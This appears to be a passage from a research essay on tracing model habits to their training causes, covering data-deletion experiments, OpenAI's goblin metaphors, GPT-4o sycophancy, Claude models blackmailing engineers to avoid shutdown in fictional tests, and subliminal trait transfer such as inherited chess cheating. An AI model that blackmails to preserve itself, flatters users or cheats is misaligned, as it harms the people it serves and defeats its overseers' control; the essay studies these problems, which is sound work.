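A successful test of this kind supports the claim that making this edit to these data, and then training this model by this procedure, lowers this measurement by about this much on average. Each of these details matters. Paulo and colleagues' results depended on the model, Google DeepMind's on whether the edit deleted or replaced data, and Chen, Luo and Pan's on when training stopped.

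Deleting the examples that Goodfire's probe identified removed most of the habit, so in one sense Goodfire can fairly describe them as responsible for it. But edits based on the judge's and the gradients' rankings also reduced the habit, and different rankings pointed to different sets of four suspect models. If several edits work, the success of one can't show that the examples it targeted were the cause and that those targeted by the others were not.

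Suppose two rankings identify separate groups of training examples, A and B, and deleting either group lowers the rate of a harmful behaviour from 40% to 20%. Each group might independently contribute 20 points, in which case deleting both would bring the rate to zero. Alternatively, 20 of the points might require A and B together, in which case deleting both would still leave the rate at 20%. Each single deletion would count as a success in both cases, so distinguishing them requires deleting both groups at once. The studies described here rarely test such combinations.

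A group whose deletion changes the behaviour can also include examples that had no effect. Perhaps only 10,000 of Goodfire's 30,000 pairs contributed, and deleting the rest made no difference. Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause excludes superfluous parts, but a single deletion doesn't test for them. Paulo and colleagues go further than most by training on separate tenths of the data. This shows that the ranking is informative throughout, but it doesn't measure the effect of any one example.

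The cause can also lie earlier, in how the data was made. To build the preference data, OLMo 2's developers had several language models answer each prompt, then asked GPT-4o to grade the answers and accepted the best. If the grading instructions gave too much credit for following directions about length and tone, rewriting them might have prevented the habit without any ranking of examples. This would be consistent with Goodfire's result, because the grading would have caused the bad pairs, which would have caused the habit. Whether a developer calls the grading or the pairs the cause depends largely on which they can change.

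### Whether a working repair is enough

A developer who wants to stop a model from helping with harmful requests may not care whether an edit to the training data removed the true cause, as long as the edit works. Doctors likewise prescribe treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Retraining also has an advantage over most medical evidence, because the developer can repeat it with as many random seeds as the budget allows.

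If a developer plans to train with the edited data and the same procedure, the average effect of the edit is what they need to know for the immediate decision. Working out which of 30,000 pairs caused the behaviour would not help them make it.

Problems arise when a repair has to cover more behaviour than the test did. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), preference training seemed to leave overall sycophancy about the same, but it had made the model praise users who sent profound-sounding nonsense about physics. A developer who checked a repair with the general sycophancy test would have seen nothing wrong before or after it. Goodfire had some idea of where to look because it had examined which concepts the data would strengthen. Even with the source known, the company's edits did not completely remove the praise, and they only partly reduced another new behaviour, inventing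 web links in answers about sensitive subjects.

In the same work, Goodfire created a known cause by inserting mentions of goblins into some of the preferred answers. The trained model then brought up goblins in about half its replies on unrelated subjects. Goodfire found the planted data and tested four remedies that changed the data or the training. A developer who knows the cause can choose among remedies by their side effects and cost, but one who doesn't know it can't tell whether a remedy has removed the source or is only suppressing it.

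That difference matters for the next model. Suppose the fault in OLMo 2's preference data came from the grading. Deleting 30,000 pairs would repair the current dataset, but the same grading would put similar pairs into the next one, and the developer would have to find and delete them again. The developer couldn't rely on the old ranking to do this, because Paulo and colleagues found that rankings become less effective when applied to a different model. Without knowing what caused the fault, the developer would have to test the repair again whenever the data or the model changed.

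A failed repair is harder to interpret without a diagnosis. Deleting the prompts about dates did not fix Gemini's behaviour, but when the researchers asked why, they found that replacing the answers worked. A developer who cared only about results would have moved on to other data after the deletion failed.

A developer therefore needs to diagnose the fault more thoroughly if more will change after the repair. The retraining result can be relied on when correcting a single dataset for a single model. A developer who also wants to prevent the fault in future should at least compare deleting the suspect data with replacing it, test the suspect groups in combination, and add the suspect data to clean data to see whether the behaviour returns.

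All of these tests require the training data, the training procedure, and copies of the model saved between training stages. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, publishes all three, which is why so many of these experiments use OLMo. Even with that access, Ai2 says only that Goodfire traced part of the increase in harmful compliance to particular preference pairs.

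## Diagnosing released models that learn from their own outputs

The experiments on OLMo and Gemini edited some training examples and left the rest unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the replies it learns from, so removing one reply can change all the replies that follow. The same thing happens more slowly when a developer fine-tunes a new model on an older model's answers. An instruction to remove examples must therefore also specify whether to keep the later data as they were or have the altered model generate them again.

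### Keeping or regenerating the later data

Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of its replies, and its reward favours flattery. Each round of training raises the rate by a tenth of its current value, because the more often the model flatters, the more flattery there is for the reward to reinforce. After ten rounds the rate is 51.9%.

If the developer cancels the first round's update but uses the original replies in the other nine rounds, those rounds add as much as before and the final rate is 49.9%. If the altered model writes new replies instead, each later round starts lower and adds less, and the final rate is 47.2%. The first round therefore contributed 2.0 or 4.7 points, depending on whether the later replies are kept or regenerated.

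Rege (2026) proves in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that the two effects can even have opposite signs for a learner that makes only two choices. Suppose one gushing reply raises the flattery rate by 2 points. It also leads the model to write five more gushing replies, which an automatic check penalises, and each penalty lowers the rate by 1 point. If the developer removes the first reply but keeps the later data, the final rate is 2 points lower. If the developer removes the first reply and has the model generate the later data again, the five penalised replies never appear and the final rate is 3 points higher.

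Training records are not generally enough to calculate the effect of an alteration when later data is regenerated. Rege shows that this holds even if the developer knows how likely every possible sequence of later data was and how the altered model would respond to each, because the developer still needs to know how the alteration would change those probabilities.

There is an exception when the model affects later data only through its own choices, for example when it answers a fixed list of prompts and a fixed program grades the answers. The developer can then reweight the recorded replies, counting a reply twice if the altered model would have been twice as likely to write it. This does not work if users supply the prompts and change what they ask in response to the model.

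The difference may be small in practice. Rege proves that it shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided that no choice is nearly certain or nearly impossible. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect with regenerated data by adding a term to the rule for unrolled differentiation, to track how a change in the model alters the data it collects. They tested the predictions on two simulated robots, retraining with newly collected data. For one robot, the linear datamodeling score was 0.192 with the term and 0.191 without it. For the other, it was 0.218 either way.

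However, these tests covered only two rounds of training. In the flattery example, the two effects differ by 0.2 points after two rounds and by 2.7 after ten. Liu and colleagues caution that the extra term may not always be small. They also found that, in a simulated moon landing, some actions that seemed harmful within one round of training improved the model over several.

### The goblin investigation

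From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select.

The investigation began with usage figures. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. Nerdy's prompt asked for playful language, which could by itself explain some of this difference.

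OpenAI therefore examined the training rewards. It compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That figure does not show how large the preference was, or whether the words themselves caused it, since the replies that contained them may also have been more playful. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the same replies would be an easy way to test this, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

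Two further steps in the explanation are inferences:

- **Spread to other contexts.** The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred. Another reward that favoured playful language everywhere could also have produced the parallel rise.
- **Spread to later models.** Developers reuse some of a model's replies as fine-tuning data, which can reinforce the habit. OpenAI found many examples with creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, but their presence does not show how much they contributed.

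Goodfire's experiment with planted goblins makes the first inference more plausible by showing that such a spread can happen, but it does not show that one did happen in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's interventions did not test what caused the creature mentions. Mentions in GPT-5.4's responses dropped when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this changed the model's prompts, not its training. Since Nerdy responses contained two thirds of the mentions, the total would have fallen by about two thirds even if the reward had played no part. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out examples with creature words, but it has not published a comparison of models trained with and without these changes.

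OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit did not depend on the personality's prompt. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may still have been in use, or the creature examples in the fine-tuning data may have been enough to cause the habit. If each was enough on its own, removing only one would have changed little.

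Whether the Nerdy reward caused GPT-5.5's goblins also depends on whether the counterfactual lets the later data change. Without the reward, earlier models would probably have written fewer goblins, and GPT-5.5 would have learned from different examples. A counterfactual that keeps GPT-5.5's actual fine-tuning data leaves out the reward's effect through earlier models.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy rests on less evidence. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Later that week, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of memory, and fresher data. It said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

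Restoring the previous version brought back more balanced behaviour, which is strong evidence that the update as a whole made the released model more sycophantic. But the rollback does not separate the effects of the individual changes. OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial by itself does not help much, because the company's release checks did not test for sycophancy, so a change could have passed them all while making the model more flattering.

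There may also be no answer to how much each change contributed. If two changes had an effect only together, removing either one would eliminate the whole increase, but adding either one to the old model would do nothing.

If the update weakened the main reward, as suspected, the effect of the thumbs signal probably depends on what replaces it. Suppose the main reward had a weight of 0.8 and a style reward had 0.2, and the update moved 0.3 from the main reward to the thumbs signal. A developer removing the thumbs signal could return its 0.3 to the main reward, restoring the original weights, or split it between the two remaining rewards in proportion to their current weights, giving about 0.71 to the main reward and 0.29 to style. These two choices would probably produce different models.

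### Blackmail in Claude models

Anthropic has carried out more training experiments on a more serious problem. In fictional scenarios, its Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of trials for Claude Opus 4. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
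2. The behaviour had generalised from other training, such as training to improve the model's abilities.
3. Safety training had not covered situations where the model acts through software tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in stories.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Their experiments show more directly which changes to training reduce the behaviour. The table's first three rows give the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests of Claude Sonnet 4, and the last row gives the blackmail rate in another experiment.

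| Added training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that decline similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Replies that also reason about values and ethics | 22% | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |

The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude wrote the answers and then rewrote them to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

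These interventions are good evidence about remedies, but a remedy need not reverse the original cause. Stories about kind AIs reduced blackmail, which shows that stories can influence the behaviour, but not that darker stories in the pre-training data caused it. To test that, Anthropic would have to pre-train a model without the darker stories.

Some separate evidence bears on the origin of the misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was falling back on general expectations about AIs. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account from Anthropic, also reports that when the company ran a scaled-down version of its later training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly, then levelled off.

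That result counts against the first explanation, because the training reduced the behaviour instead of encouraging it. It provides little evidence about the second, because the scaled-down version concentrated on alignment data. In a related experiment, Kutasov and colleagues deliberately chose the reinforcement learning tasks most likely to reduce misbehaviour. Neither experiment could rule out a contribution from training to write code or complete tasks.

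In the third explanation, the cause is also missing data, which cannot be found by ranking the existing examples. Several additions reduced the misbehaviour, including ethical advice, stories and safety exercises that mentioned software tools, so the absence of each passes the but-for test for at least part of the behaviour. "Gaps in safety training" describes what these absences have in common without identifying one missing dataset.

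A fix that works in the test scenarios may also leave the broader problem unsolved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like those in the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Text written by a model can pass on a trait that no reader would notice in it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

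1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes picks cats much more often than before. In the original experiments, preferences passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

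The two-parameter model shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the trait score be the model's prediction for the input (1, 0), and suppose training moved the teacher's parameters from (0, 0) to (2, 0). For the unrelated input (1, 1), the teacher's output is 2. A student that learns only this output from the same starting parameters, (0, 0), ends at (1, 1), so its trait score rises from 0 to 1. A student that starts at (3, −1) already outputs 2 and doesn't change. One that starts at (2, 2) also ends at (1, 1), but its trait score falls from 2 to 1.

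The same reasoning applies to larger models if the teacher has moved only a small distance, δ, from the shared start. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to the parameters. If the student minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is approximately

ηJᵀJδ

The dot product of this step with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative, so the student does not initially move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. This is not guaranteed for a student with a different starting point.

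A shared start helps but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many student models on numbers generated by small Pythia models that preferred a particular animal. They compared these students with controls trained on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those students.

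| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from the numbers it generated, pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, a 2026 paper by other researchers, found that number data did not carry preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between the OLMo and Qwen families in either direction.

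The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students under the model's standard opening instruction. With that instruction, up to 50.4% of answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite. Without it, the highest rate was 13.1%, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The effect also disappeared when they updated all of the model's parameters instead of a small added set, although Tang and colleagues later found it in a smaller model after updating all of its parameters.

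Traits more worrying than a love of wolves can spread this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat at a computer chess game, then trained student models built on the same base model on number sequences the teacher generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. After training on numbers, another student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts containing a female name and on none containing a male name.

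Removing suspicious passages would not prevent this. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students picked up a preference for dolphins from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and the effect was about as strong when the text contradicted the preference. But the data may still contain statistical traces. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and the Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method for recovering from the data prompts that reflect the hidden trait. Reading the text is therefore not enough to identify the cause, though analysing it with a model may be.

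One claim about a student model that loves cats is that it acquired the preference because its teacher had it when writing the numbers. An experiment can test this by keeping the prompts and replacing the teacher's answers with those of an ordinary copy of the same model. Calling any one list of numbers the cause would be misleading and less well defined, since the same list could have little effect on a student built on another model.

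### Rewards, stages and documents as causes

When looking for the cause of a habit such as flattery, it is often more useful to test a reward signal than a document. Developers use few enough rewards to test them separately and in some combinations, and a reward's effect is more likely than a document's to be distinguishable from the variation between seeds. When Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a particular reinforcement learning task causes a problem, they train with and without it. The model writes new replies in each run, so the comparison measures the task's effect when the data is regenerated.

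But a reward is not automatically well defined as a cause. Its effect depends on what happens to the other rewards' weights, as the GPT-4o example shows, and on the model that training starts from. A reward for creature metaphors can reinforce them only if the model sometimes writes them, so earlier training data are part of the cause too.

A whole training stage is harder to interpret because it combines data, rewards, a learning rate and a starting model. Sycophancy scores rose or fell during the same stage depending on the test and the baseline. Developers can still test whether a stage made a model sycophantic, but they would learn little about what to change.

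Documents remain the natural choice when the behaviour is specific, such as reciting a false date that only a few texts contain.

### What outsiders can test without the data

People outside a company can establish that a model has a habit and how the habit changes between versions. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that LM Arena, a site where users compare models, plotted how often GPT models used words such as "goblin" and "troll". OpenAI had added an instruction against mentioning creatures to Codex, its coding tool, but LM Arena did not use that instruction, so its figures showed that GPT-5.5 had the habit without it. Outsiders could only guess at the source, and one suggestion was that models trying too hard to write well fixate on a few tricks.

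They can also vary the prompt. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction about goblins from Codex, so users can measure how much the instruction suppresses the habit. This separates the effect of the prompt from that of training, but it can't separate the effect of the Nerdy reward from that of the fine-tuning examples.

If a company releases a model's parameters, outsiders can measure how sensitive the finished model is to further training on a suspect text. They can also reproduce a suspected cause on an open model. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) includes a goblin experiment that uses a playful, nerdy prompt like OpenAI's and an instruction not to mention creatures. Such experiments can show that a proposed cause could produce a habit, but the company's model may have acquired it another way.

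A company could provide much stronger evidence without releasing its data. OpenAI, for example, could train small models with the Nerdy reward, the creature examples, both, or neither, using several seeds for each combination. If it published how often the models in each group mentioned goblins, outsiders could judge whether either cause was sufficient by itself, at least in models of that size.
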